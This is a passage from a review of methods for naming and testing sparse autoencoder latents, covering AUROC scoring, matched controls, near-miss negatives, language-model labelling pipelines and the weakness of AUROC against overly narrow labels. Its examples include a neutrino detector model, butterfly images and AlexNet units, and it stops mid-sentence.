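The labels came from the detector's readings. IceCube flags a pulse as "auxiliary" when no neighbouring sensor on the same string recorded light at nearly the same time, which makes the pulse more likely to be noise. The team called an event clean if auxiliary pulses made up less than 5% of its pulses and less than 5% of its light. A clean event was bright-clean if its total light also exceeded a fixed amount. The contrast class for bright-clean events was events in which auxiliary pulses made up more than 80% of the pulses and more than 80% of the light.

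The team ranked all 1,024 latents by AUROC on the discovery set. They also calculated each latent's enrichment, which as a formula is

$$E_q(j,c) = \frac{P\big(y^{(c)}=1 \mid z_j \ge Q_q(z_j)\big)}{P\big(y^{(c)}=1\big)}$$

Here y^(c) is 1 for events that belong to concept c, and Q_q(z_j) is the q-quantile of latent j. The team set q to 0.99, which limits the top line to the 1% of events that activate the latent most. The best latent, 640, fired on 14% of events and had an enrichment of 15.4.

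The appendix gives the rules for each stage:

- A primary candidate needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the discovery set, and had to survive every matched comparison that the data allowed.
- A latent that survived the matched comparisons with a lower AUROC counted as secondary, and the team reported it separately.
- The team scored each candidate again on the validation set, without choosing a new latent or adjusting the threshold.
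- A latent counted as causal for the direction head only if removing it increased the error on the relevant events by at least 0.05°. The increase also had to be at least two standard deviations above the average for 20 control latents with similar firing rates. So did the gap between the effect on the relevant events and the effect on the contrast events.

The rules don't specify what AUROC a latent needs to "survive" a matched comparison. Latent 1006 survived on the discovery set with an AUROC of 0.699, while the counterpart of latent 640 in another SAE failed on the validation set with 0.740. The two stages may have had different standards, but a reader can't check this from the published rules.

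### Why matching is central

A latent is selective for a domain if it separates two groups of inputs because they differ in domain. The groups usually differ in many other ways, and a latent that tracks any of those differences will score above chance.

Suppose a latent fires on 80% of formal passages and 10% of informal ones, whatever their topic. If 90% of the medical passages are formal and 30% of the others are, the latent fires on 73% of medical passages and 31% of the others. By the formula for on/off latents, its AUROC is 0.71, although the latent has no connection with medicine. If the researcher pairs each medical passage with a non-medical one in the same style, the firing rates become equal and the AUROC drops to 0.50. Adding more unmatched passages from the same sources would not have helped, because the 0.71 accurately describes those sources.

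Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues matched events on five nuisance variables at once: the number of pulses, the total light, the number of non-auxiliary pulses, and the two angles that give the neutrino's true direction. They ran several matched comparisons and reported the lowest AUROC.

| Latent | AUROC on new events | Lowest AUROC after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean events (640) | 0.91 | 0.79 |
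| Clean events, secondary (1006) | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Auxiliary activity (195) | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Depth in the detector (layer 2) | 0.986 | 0.984 |

The nuisance variables therefore accounted for part of latent 640's score, but not most of it. The depth latent's score hardly changed. Latent 1006's score improved a good deal, which can happen because matching changes which events are compared.

Most candidates failed. On the discovery set, latent 946 had an enrichment of 15.2, almost the same as latent 640, and anyone browsing its top events would have seen mostly the right kind. But it fired on only 1.4% of events, and matching reduced its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.51. Matching also reduced latent 751's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.55. Latent 418's stayed at 0.59, so the nuisance variables did not explain its score, but that was still too low to pass. On the auxiliary side, latent 261 had the highest enrichment,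 19.0, but failed with an AUROC of 0.66.

Matching controls only for the variables the researcher included, and it needs similar inputs from both groups. For the auxiliary latent, the team could not also match the number of non-auxiliary pulses, because that number is almost completely different in clean and auxiliary events. Its 0.85 therefore comes from a weaker set of controls. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in studies of how a text affects its readers. If researchers control for a detailed numerical summary of the text, that summary also encodes whether the text has the feature of interest, so they have no comparable texts without the feature. A cruder summary leaves other differences uncontrolled.

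### Random negatives and near misses

The contrast class (the passages used as negatives) can change a score as much as the latent does. Suppose a latent fires on every medical passage, on 60% of biology passages and on 1% of everything else. Its AUROC for medical text is 0.99 against random web text that is 1% biology, 0.85 against an equal mixture of biology and other text, and 0.70 against biology alone. A researcher who can adjust the mixture of negatives after looking at the latent can get almost any score in this range.

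Random negatives show how often the latent would give a false alarm in ordinary use. Near misses, also called hard negatives, share as much as possible with the domain except the property in the label, so they test whether the label is the right one. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends testing a description on new positives and hard negatives to see whether it picks out the intended property or some alternative.

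Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used near misses to find out what latent 640 responds to. In their main comparison, the clean events were also brighter, so the latent might have tracked either property. They then compared bright-clean events with dim events that met the same standard of cleanliness. The AUROC was 0.82, so the latent does respond to brightness. It also responds to cleanliness, since the AUROC was still 0.79 after they matched the total light, so they named it "bright-clean" rather than "clean". The dim-clean comparison also eliminated most of the weaker candidates.

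*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) found a similar effect when training text encoders to recognise whether two answers state the same fact. The mean AUROC was 0.705 when the negatives were answers to different questions. It rose to 0.759 when they were wrong answers to the same question, because the encoder could no longer succeed by recognising the topic. The experiment varied the training data rather than the test data, but the same reasoning applies to testing a latent, which can pass an easy comparison on topic alone.

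Testing a latent only against near misses isn't enough, because it could separate medicine from biology perfectly and still fire on half of all cookery blogs. It makes sense to choose both near-miss and unrelated negatives in advance and report their scores separately, since a single average depends on how many of each the researcher included.

### What replicated, and what the model used

The team trained three more SAEs on the same data with different random starting points. Each had a counterpart of latent 640, the bright-clean latent, with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.996 on new events. The bright-clean latent passed every matched comparison in three of the four SAEs. The auxiliary latent passed them all only in the original SAE; two of the others had weaker versions of it, and one had none. The evidence for a bright-clean latent is much stronger than the evidence for an auxiliary one,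 although the two had similar scores in the first SAE.

The team tested whether the model used the latents by setting each one to zero, rebuilding the 256 numbers and passing them to the direction head. For scale, replacing all 256 numbers with their averages changed the predicted direction by about 56°. Removing latent 640 increased the error by only 0.034°, close to the 0.024° for unrelated latents with similar firing rates. Removing a family of 194 latents that respond more to cleaner events also made no difference, and neither did writing bright-clean values into auxiliary events.

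Latent 973, the dense latent whose average activation rises with total light, failed the selectivity test, with an AUROC of only 0.56 for clean events. But removing it increased the error by 15.0° on bright-clean events and by 10.9° on dim-clean ones. Raising it above its natural value also made the predictions worse, so the direction head doesn't seem to use it as a measure of brightness. The researchers think the latent helps keep all 256 numbers in a normal range.

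The team then trained a second output network on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of the direction error. This time, removing latent 640 raised the predicted error by roughly a third, far more than removing the control latents, and the result held in all four SAEs. This makes sense because bright, clean events are easier to reconstruct. A latent can therefore matter to one part of a system but not to another.

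The fixed rules also kept the team from overcounting replications. The team had planned to rescale the counterpart of latent 973 in each of four SAEs and see whether the predicted error changed steadily. It did in three. In the fourth, two latents shared the role of latent 973. Rescaling them together produced the expected pattern, but the team labelled that result post hoc and left the count at three.

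The 2026 paper *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* labelled each language-model latent with the next word most over-represented among its activations, then used new text to test whether removing the latent harmed predictions of that word more than other predictions. It did for 45% of the strongly enriched latents and 0.5% of control latents with similar activity. The enrichment was therefore informative, but more than half of the strongly enriched latents' labels failed the test.

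### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about naming the domain first is that researchers can test only what they have thought of. Most of the 1,024 neutrino latents matched none of the concepts on the team's list. The team also measured which changes to the 256 numbers affected the direction head most. One direction of change accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity, and it matched no concept they could name, so a longer list of domains might not have helped.

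Supporters of domain-first testing reply that they accept exploration, provided that the name is then tested on new data. The neutrino team found direction-tracking latents by exploring, including 207 for the neutrino's vertical angle alone, and these later failed the matched comparisons. Had the team stopped after exploring, it could have published 207 names for latents that track direction. The reply is less convincing for rare concepts, which may have too few examples to divide between discovery and testing.

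Another objection is that labels may be missing or wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the latent's activation, they pull the score towards chance in a predictable way. When a share a of the "domain" inputs really belong outside it, and a share b of the "outside" inputs really belong to the domain,

$$\text{AUROC}_{observed} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-a-b)\left(\text{AUROC}_{true}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

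With 10% errors on each side, a perfect latent would score 0.90. A researcher can estimate the error rates a and b by checking a sample by hand, and set the threshold accordingly. Systematic errors do more damage. If someone labels passages as medical whenever they contain the word "patient", a latent that detects only that word will get a perfect score.

Sometimes the data have no label for the domain. The neutrino data did not record whether an event was a long track or a compact burst, so the team had to build a substitute label from the pulse patterns, and no latent passed the test for it. A partial remedy is to alter the inputs and predict how the latents will respond. When the team added artificial auxiliary pulses to events, the auxiliary latent became more active and the bright-clean latent became less active. This supports both names without relying on the event labels.

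Finally, a failed test may reflect the dictionary rather than the model. In the neutrino model's last layer, the best latent for depth had an AUROC of 0.598, and a researcher who looked only there might have concluded that the model does not represent depth. The latent that scored 0.986 came from an SAE on layer 2. The result also depends on the SAE's training objective. When the team trained SAEs on the same model to preserve only the direction head's output, the best bright-clean latent scored about 0.53.

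Language models have the same problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and counted a latent as shared if another SAE had one pointing in a similar direction. In five models, only 47% to 63% of latents were shared. So when a latent fails a test, an SAE trained from another starting point might contain a better version of it.

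A concept may also have no latent of its own because the network spreads it over many units. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers could still read task information from prefrontal cortex activity after excluding every neuron selective for it. The paper recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis too. In the neutrino model, a linear probe, which can combine all 256 numbers, explained 52% of the variance in how line-like an event was, while the best single latent explained 12%. Another probe distinguished events with large direction errors from those with small errors at an AUROC of 0.925, but no latent passed the test for that either.

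The best reply is to decide in advance what a failure would mean. If no latent passes, the researcher can reject the claim that this SAE has a selective latent for the domain, but can't conclude that the model doesn't represent the domain. Training a linear probe on the same activations helps to distinguish these possibilities. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information but the SAE has not isolated it in one latent. If the probe also fails, the information may still exist in another layer, as it did for depth, or in a form the probe can't read.

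## The case for reading the features before naming them

Most of the 1,024 neutrino latents matched nothing on the researchers' list of concepts. Advocates of exploratory labelling regard such unmatched latents as the best reason to train an SAE. Training doesn't use concept labels, so some latents may respond to properties that no researcher would have thought to test.

### Known and unknown concepts

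Peng, Movva and colleagues made this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025), after several poor results for SAEs. On 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained on the model's ordinary activations. In AxBench, which covered 500 concepts, simpler methods beat SAEs both at detecting a concept and at making a model write about it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving SAE research a lower priority.

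Peng and colleagues accept these results, but they point out that researchers supplied the concept in all of those tasks. SAEs had done better when the task was to find the concept. In one example, researchers examined a language model that had just written a line of verse ending in "grab it". They found an active latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit", the word that ended the next line. The model therefore seemed to represent the rhyme before it wrote the line, and interventions supported this. Researchers choosing domains to test in advance would be unlikely to include words that rhyme with "it".

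A latent's value is calculated from the model's activations, so it can't contain information that the activations lack. Anyone with labelled examples of a concept may as well train a classifier on the activations directly. But this works only for concepts that someone has already thought of and labelled. An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts, many of them narrow enough to be informative. A latent for animals in general, for example, would not have shown whether the model had already selected "rabbit".

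Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents are less of a problem for discovery than for detection. If a latent misses half of all protest headlines, a detector built on it will miss them too. But if a researcher only uses the latent to form the hypothesis that protest headlines get more clicks, they can test it by marking the headlines by hand and counting the clicks, so the latent's misses don't affect the result. The test can still show that the hypothesis is false, although it comes after the latent has been named. However, researchers may never notice a latent that misses most of its concept.

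### From latents to hypotheses

One of the successes that Peng and colleagues cite is HypotheSAEs, a procedure that Movva, Peng and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). It is for collections of texts that each have an outcome, such as headlines with click rates, and it has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each text into 1,536 numbers, and the researcher trains a small SAE, with roughly a thousand latents, on those numbers. The outcomes play no part in this step.
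2. A regression predicts the outcome from the latents. A penalty pushes most of the coefficients to zero, and the researcher adjusts it until the desired number of latents, such as 20, remains.
3. A language model reads ten texts that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and names a concept that separates them. It does this three times, and the researcher keeps the name that best predicts which of 200 texts are strong and which are weak.

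The names then serve as hypotheses. To test them, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark which held-out texts contained the named concepts, without using the latents, and checked whether the marks predicted the outcome.

Movva and colleagues also proved a result about when a predictive latent leads to a predictive name. Let Z be 1 if the latent fires on a text and Ẑ be 1 if the text contains the named concept, and let the outcome Y lie between 0 and 1. The separation S(Z) is the difference between the average outcome when the latent fires and when it doesn't, ignoring sign, and S(Ẑ) is the same for the concept. Then

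$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)| \le \frac{1-m}{\min\{P(\hat Z=0),\,P(Z=0)\}}$$

where m is the smaller of two shares: the share of the latent's texts that contain the concept, and the share of the concept's texts that activate the latent. Suppose the latent and the concept each occur in 5% of texts and m is 0.9. The two separations can then differ by at most 0.11, so a latent with a separation of 0.20 guarantees a name with at least 0.09. If m is 0.75, the limit is 0.26 and the theorem guarantees nothing. For most real labels, then, the evidence has to come from the held-out texts.

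Movva and colleagues generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: pairs of headlines for the same article, restaurant reviews, and speeches in the US Congress. On held-out texts, 45 of the 60 were significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. Correcting for 20 is enough, even though the method searched about a thousand latents, because the search used different texts and only 20 hypotheses per dataset were tested on the held-out ones.

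Most of the individual effects were small. For example, headlines that mention being surprised or shocked got more clicks, but this property alone predicted the better headline of a pair with an AUROC of 0.56. All 20 headline hypotheses together reached 0.69.

The procedure also found patterns that earlier analysts had missed. Political scientists had listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches, and counts of those phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUROC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant after controlling for the phrases.

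These findings, however, are about headlines and speeches, not latents. HypotheSAEs discards each latent after naming it, and a name can predict clicks even if it describes its latent badly. Labelling the latent itself requires testing the name against the latent's activations.

### Searching a list of concepts

If the data already have many labels, the researcher can search them for the one that fits a unit best. Bykov and colleagues do this for image models with a method called INVERT. It computes a unit's AUROC for every concept on the list and keeps the highest. Many units respond to several kinds of object, so INVERT also tries combinations such as "dog OR llama", and looks for

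$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \text{AUROC}(f,\varphi)$$

where f is the unit's activation and φ is any formula, up to a fixed length, that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

Checking every formula would take too long. The team used 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories such as "truck". These 1,473 concepts form about 530 million groups of three, before counting the choice of operators. INVERT therefore uses beam search. It scores the single concepts and keeps the best few, then joins each of those to every concept on the list and again keeps the best few. It repeats this until the formulas reach the maximum length. This requires thousands of calculations rather than hundreds of millions, but it can miss a good formula if the parts score badly on their own.

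The search also needs a minimum share of images that a concept must cover. Without one, the best-scoring formula is usually a single class, which covers only 0.1% of the images. For one neuron in ResNet18, a small image classifier, the best formula under a low minimum was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUROC of 0.96. A minimum of 0.5% changed the label to "recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup", at 0.92. A minimum of 1% produced "public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car", at 0.82. The neuron's label therefore depended partly on a setting that the researcher chose.

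In 2023, INVERT clearly improved on Network Dissection, an older method that compares the part of an image where a neuron fires with outlines of the objects in it. Bykov and colleagues tested both methods on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each neuron stands for one class. On ResNet18, INVERT named 73.2% correctly and Network Dissection 19.2%. This gap probably exaggerates the difference between the methods, because the team had to make the outlines for ImageNet from rectangular boxes. On two models that outline objects, INVERT scored 98.8% to Network Dissection's 95.1% on one, and they tied on the other. Output neurons are also an easy case, since training made each one detect a class on the list, so accuracy for hidden neurons could be much lower.

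The best label for one hidden neuron in the same ResNet18 was at first "African chameleon". The team suspected that the model had learned to recognise Chinese watermarks, which appear on some ImageNet photographs, so they added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones. The best label then became "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99. "African chameleon" had been statistically significant (though a p-value may not mean much after such a search), but it was only the best of the available names.

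### Labels written by a language model

A language model can write a label without a preset list to choose from. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. It is now a software library called Delphi, and many researchers treat it as the standard. The team ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens with the activating tokens marked, and asked it for a short description. They estimated the cost at $200 per million latents.

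The pipeline then treats the label as a classifier and measures how well it predicts the latent's behaviour. A language model reads the label and a set of excerpts, and does one of two tasks:

- In detection, it judges whether each excerpt activates the latent.
- In fuzzing, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and it judges whether those are the tokens that activate the latent.

Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gave the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would help a scorer find the right token but not the right excerpts, so it should score better on fuzzing than on detection. Paulo and colleagues compared both scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

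A poor label can get a high detection score because half the test excerpts activate the latent and half don't. Suppose a latent fires on one passage in 1,000, and the label matches 90% of the activating passages but also 5% of the rest. Its detection accuracy is 92.5%, but in ordinary text, fewer than 2% of the passages it matches would activate the latent. Drawing the non-activating excerpts at random makes the test even easier, as EleutherAI acknowledged. Latents from untrained networks can also get good label scores, so a high score doesn't show that the network learned the concept.

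Some latents are better labelled by their effect on the model's output than by the input that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

The traditional way to name a unit is to read the inputs that activate it most, but these show only the top of its activation range. Suppose a latent fires on 500 medical passages with a strength of about 10 and on 500 recipes with a strength of about 5. The top 20 texts would all be medical, as would the top 200. A careful reader would call it a medical latent, although half of the texts it fires on are recipes.

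Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from a latent's strongest examples with labels written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths. The former were better at ruling out text that doesn't activate the latent, but they missed more of the text that does, especially where the activation was weak. A test that used only strong activations would not have revealed this. However, when examples are sampled evenly from the whole range, the language model sometimes writes a label so broad that it means little.

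Weak activations carry information that a label written from the top examples may leave out. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this without labels in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. A reader sees five excerpts, four that activate the latent with similar strength and one that doesn't activate it, and has to pick the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents and were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They were right 78% of the time on the strongest activations, and less often on weak ones, though their accuracy there was still well above chance.

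A latent can also respond to different things at different activation strengths. In another version of the task, all five excerpts activated the latent, four strongly and one weakly. A language model picked out the weak one 51% of the time. If every latent had represented a single yes-or-no property, the model should have done little better than guessing.

### Agents that test their own labels

Researchers have built agents (language models that can use tools) to test labels by writing new text and checking whether the latent fires. In Han, Xu and colleagues' *SAGE* (2025), the agent reads a latent's ten strongest examples and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the latent, runs it through the model, and measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another test. At the end it combines the explanations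 it accepted, so a latent that responds to two unrelated things can have a two-part label.

Neuronpedia, an online library of latents, already labelled one latent as detecting English contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", and neither activated it. The latent responded only to "can't". A list of top examples could not have established this, because "won't" might be missing from the list only because it activates the latent less.

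Han and colleagues compared the agent with the Neuronpedia method on 120 latents from three language models, using GPT-5 to write the labels in both cases. On average, 59% of the texts written from the agent's labels activated the latent, against 30% for the Neuronpedia labels. The agent's advantage was much smaller in predicting activations on existing text (0.71 against 0.64). This makes sense because the agent works by writing texts that should activate the latent, and the first measure is based on the same task.

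Parkhamchuk and Payne got a less encouraging result in 2026. They checked Delphi's labels for 50 latents in a small Gemma model and judged that 19 (38%) failed. Seven labels were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the latent was about the model's next word, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear. They then built an agent with tools for each of these problems and compared it with Delphi and with human interpretability experts on 27 latents. The embedding score in the table measures how similar a label is to the activating texts after a model turns both into vectors.

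| Source of the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Their summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The 58% is the experts' detection score, while the other two figures are averages, so the fair comparison is with the experts' average of 68%, which is still much lower.

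Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scoring is at fault. One expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and got a detection score of 59%, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", got 97.5%. The experts had tried to account for weak activations, which make up over 98% of the total and are much noisier than the strong ones. The language model that did the scoring seemed to misinterpret their qualifications. One expert label scored 30.5%, although it had worked when people tested it by hand. An uninformative label should have scored about 50%, which is chance, so the scorer was probably misapplying this one.

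This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that the experts' labels were better comes mostly from the researchers' own judgement on 27 latents. The evidence that people can game the scores is clearer. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent.

### Measuring several things at once

If labels can fail in several ways, one score can't reveal all of them. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures:

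- Clarity: a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the test is whether these activate the latent more than random texts do.
- Responsiveness: a language model rates real texts, sampled from across the activation range, for whether they contain the concept. The test is whether the latent is more active on those that do.
- Purity: this uses the same rated texts, but measures average precision, which falls if other kinds of text also activate the latent strongly.
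- Faithfulness: the researcher changes the latent's value and measures whether the model writes about the concept more often.

Clarity and responsiveness are rescaled AUROCs, like the selectivity score of Beattie and colleagues, so a clarity of 0.43 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72.

A label can score high on some of these measures and low on others. One latent fires on the expression "under someone's belt" and was labelled "belt". Real texts that activate it contain the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity are high. But a language model that writes about belts will mostly describe clothing, which doesn't activate the latent, so clarity is low. Puri and colleagues also took another team's labels for ordinary neurons and kept the 10% that best predicted how strongly the neuron activated. This selection hardly improved clarity and responsiveness, and it made purity worse.

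For latents from layer 20 of a small Gemma model, Puri and colleagues compared three kinds of label:

| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Their own, from the strongest examples | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| From the output words that the latent promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Better prompts and cleaner data improved the first three scores considerably, even though the examples still came from the top of the range. So some bad labels in public libraries come from careless labelling rather than from the latents. The choice of measure can also change which SAE looks better. Puri and colleagues found that labels fitted worse for an SAE with 65,000 latents than for one with 16,000, whereas Paulo and colleagues, who used detection and fuzzing, found that larger SAEs scored higher.

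### Labels on new data

People who use a label assume that it will hold for data that nobody examined when writing it. Direct tests of this assumption seem scarce, and the evidence is mixed. Paulo and colleagues found that label scores were similar whether or not the text came from the SAE's training data. But in a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of latents never fired in the team's 10 million tokens of new text, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

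Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, reused an SAE with 61,521 existing labels to find differences between chatbots. They looked for latents that fired on more of one chatbot's answers than on the others', and used the labels to suggest what each difference was. They first relabelled the top 200 latents to limit the damage from bad labels, and later had a language model check each suggested difference against the answers. One difference that passed was Grok-4's tendency to clarify ambiguous questions, which it did about 20 percentage points more often than nine other models. The relabelling suggests that Jiang and colleagues didn't trust the old labels on the new task, although it doesn't show that the change of data made them bad.

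The most detailed case comes from genetics. Evo 2 is a language model for DNA, and its developers reported a latent, f/19746, that responds to prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the latent on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or fired in unrelated regions.

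Lindsey and colleagues turned the latent into a detector by smoothing its signal and merging nearby peaks. They scored it by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. The latent averaged 0.636, against 0.680 for a classifier they trained on Evo 2's ordinary activations and about 0.79 for the best specialised program. Peng and colleagues would expect the trained classifier to do better, since prophages are a known concept. The latent still came fairly close, which is impressive given that an SAE learned it without labels. But someone who had looked only at the clean genomes would have thought the latent far more reliable than it is.

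Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the annotations. Together, the models in the benchmark flagged 305 regions that had no prophage annotation. A manual review found that 22 of them were likely phages and many others were different kinds of mobile DNA, which look similar. If f/19746 also responds to those other kinds, "prophage" is too narrow a name for it, but the review didn't examine this latent separately.

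### Recovering traits that biologists already knew

Exploration is hard to evaluate because there is no known answer to check a real discovery against. Beattie and colleagues therefore tested whether it could recover something already known. The butterflies *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists have spent decades working out the small differences between them. The team trained SAEs on 24,800 butterfly images with no information about those differences, then ranked the latents by how well they separated the two species in three pairs of lookalike subspecies.

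A *Heliconius* expert on the team then examined the top five latents for each pair. The highest-ranked latent matched a known trait for all three pairs: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the hindwing rays, and the position of the red patch on the forewing. For each pair, three to five of the five latents matched known traits. The ranking also exposed a labelling error, since one of the images that ranked highest for *melpomene* was an *erato*.

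Beattie and colleagues call this rediscovery and claim no new biology. The result is still good evidence that a simple AUROC ranking can reduce 16,384 latents to a handful worth an expert's time. The test can't show how well the method would find an unknown trait, because a latent for a real but undescribed difference would have counted as a miss.

Their other experiments suggest that exploration works worst for rare things. In photographs of fish, body parts that took up more of the images had better latents. On a general set of labelled scenes, their best SAE had a reasonably precise latent for only 58% of the object classes. Someone browsing its latents would be unlikely to notice the other 42%, even though the SAE wasn't trained to ignore them.

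### How an exploratory label becomes testable

Supporters of domain-first testing accept exploration if a test on new data follows, and researchers who explore can run one. They can split the documents into two halves before starting, write the label from examples across the whole activation range in one half, and then fix its wording. Next, they have people or a language model mark the other half for the named concept without seeing any activations, and compare the marks with the latent's activations. The label then serves as the domain definition in an ordinary hypothesis-driven test, to which the researchers can add near-miss negatives and matched controls.

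The second half has to stay unused until the label's wording is final. If an agent revises its label after every test, those tests can't serve as evidence for the final label, so the final score needs new texts. It also helps to have a different model, or a person, judge which texts fit the label, because a language model that reads "belt" too literally when it writes a label may read it the same way when it applies one.

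A researcher can test a latent even when nobody can put into words what it responds to. Paulo and Belrose argue that such a latent is still interpretable if people can tell its activating texts from others. To test it, the researcher gives the markers a set of activating excerpts instead of a label and asks them to sort new texts by resemblance.

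## Can AUROC tell the right label from one that is too narrow or too broad?

Researchers often test a label, whether it comes from a hypothesis or from reading examples, by calculating an AUROC from the label and the latent's activations. A high score shows that the two are related, but the label may still be too narrow or too broad. For example, a latent for medicine separates cardiology articles from ordinary text very well, so a researcher who tests only "cardiology" may choose a label that is too narrow. Researchers disagree about how well AUROC detects such mistakes and whether other metrics do better.

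### One latent and three labels

Suppose a latent fires on 100 of 10,000 inputs, always at the same strength. The right label covers exactly those 100. A narrow label covers only 50 of them, and a broad label covers all 100 plus another 100 that don't activate the latent.

| Label | AUROC | Average precision | F1 | Correlation | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (100 inputs) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
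| Too narrow (50 inputs) | 0.9975 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100 |
| Too broad (200 inputs) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 50 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Correlation is the Pearson correlation between the activation and a label of 0 or 1. Enrichment is calculated for the inputs on which the latent fires.

Both wrong labels are off by a factor of two, but the AUROC drops by 0.25 for the broad one and by only 0.0025 for the narrow one. The narrow label wrongly puts 50 activating inputs among the negatives, where they are 0.5% of 9,950. If a latent fires on exactly the right inputs, and these are a share γ of the data, then a label that covers half of them lowers the AUROC by

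$$\frac{\gamma}{2(2-\gamma)}$$

This is 0.026 when γ is 10%, 0.0025 when it is 1%, and 0.00025 when it is 0.1%. A label twice as broad as it should be lowers the AUROC by 0.25, however rare the domain is.

The same arithmetic applies when a researcher starts with a domain and searches for a latent. Suppose 50 of 10,000 inputs belong to the domain. Latent A fires on 49 of those 50 and on nothing else, while latent B fires on all 50 and on 50 unrelated inputs. AUROC is higher for B (0.9975, against 0.99 for A), even though half the inputs B fires on are outside the domain. Average precision is much higher for A (0.98, against 0.50 for B).

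### The AlexNet units

Before SAEs became common, image researchers had a similar dispute about whether hidden units detected objects in AlexNet, a 2012 classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One group examined the 60 images that activated a unit most, and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% of those images showed the same thing. Another group compared mean activations, using a formula similar to the class selectivity index.

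In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same units, using 721,536 images that AlexNet had classified correctly. The hidden unit with the highest mean-based selectivity scored 0.94, but only 11% of its top 100 images came from the favoured class. Means can mislead because many images don't activate a unit at all, so a class with fewer zeros gets a relatively high mean even if other classes produce the strongest activations. Another unit had a selectivity of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14%.

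Gale and colleagues also found that a unit can score highly for a class even when most of the images that activate it belong to other classes, a problem that applies directly to AUROC. For each unit, they looked for the class and threshold with the highest informedness, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The best unit reached 0.91, for Monarch butterflies. If that unit were on above the threshold and off below it, its AUROC would be (1 + 0.91)/2, or about 0.96. But only 1,241 of the images showed Monarchs. A unit that fired on 95% of those and on 4% of the other images would also have an informedness of 0.91, with about 1,200 hits and 29,000 false alarms. For every unit they tested, at least 96% of the images above the best threshold belonged to other classes.

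Raising the threshold increases precision but lowers sensitivity. When the threshold kept only the top 60 images for another Monarch unit, 59 showed Monarchs, but those were just 5% of all the Monarch images.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, set out to test the metrics rather than the units. They collected 18 metrics, covering the evaluations in 19 earlier studies, and expressed each as a comparison of two lists: a unit's activation on every input, and the label's value on every input. They reasoned that a correct label should score higher than a version of itself that is too narrow or too broad, and designed two tests:

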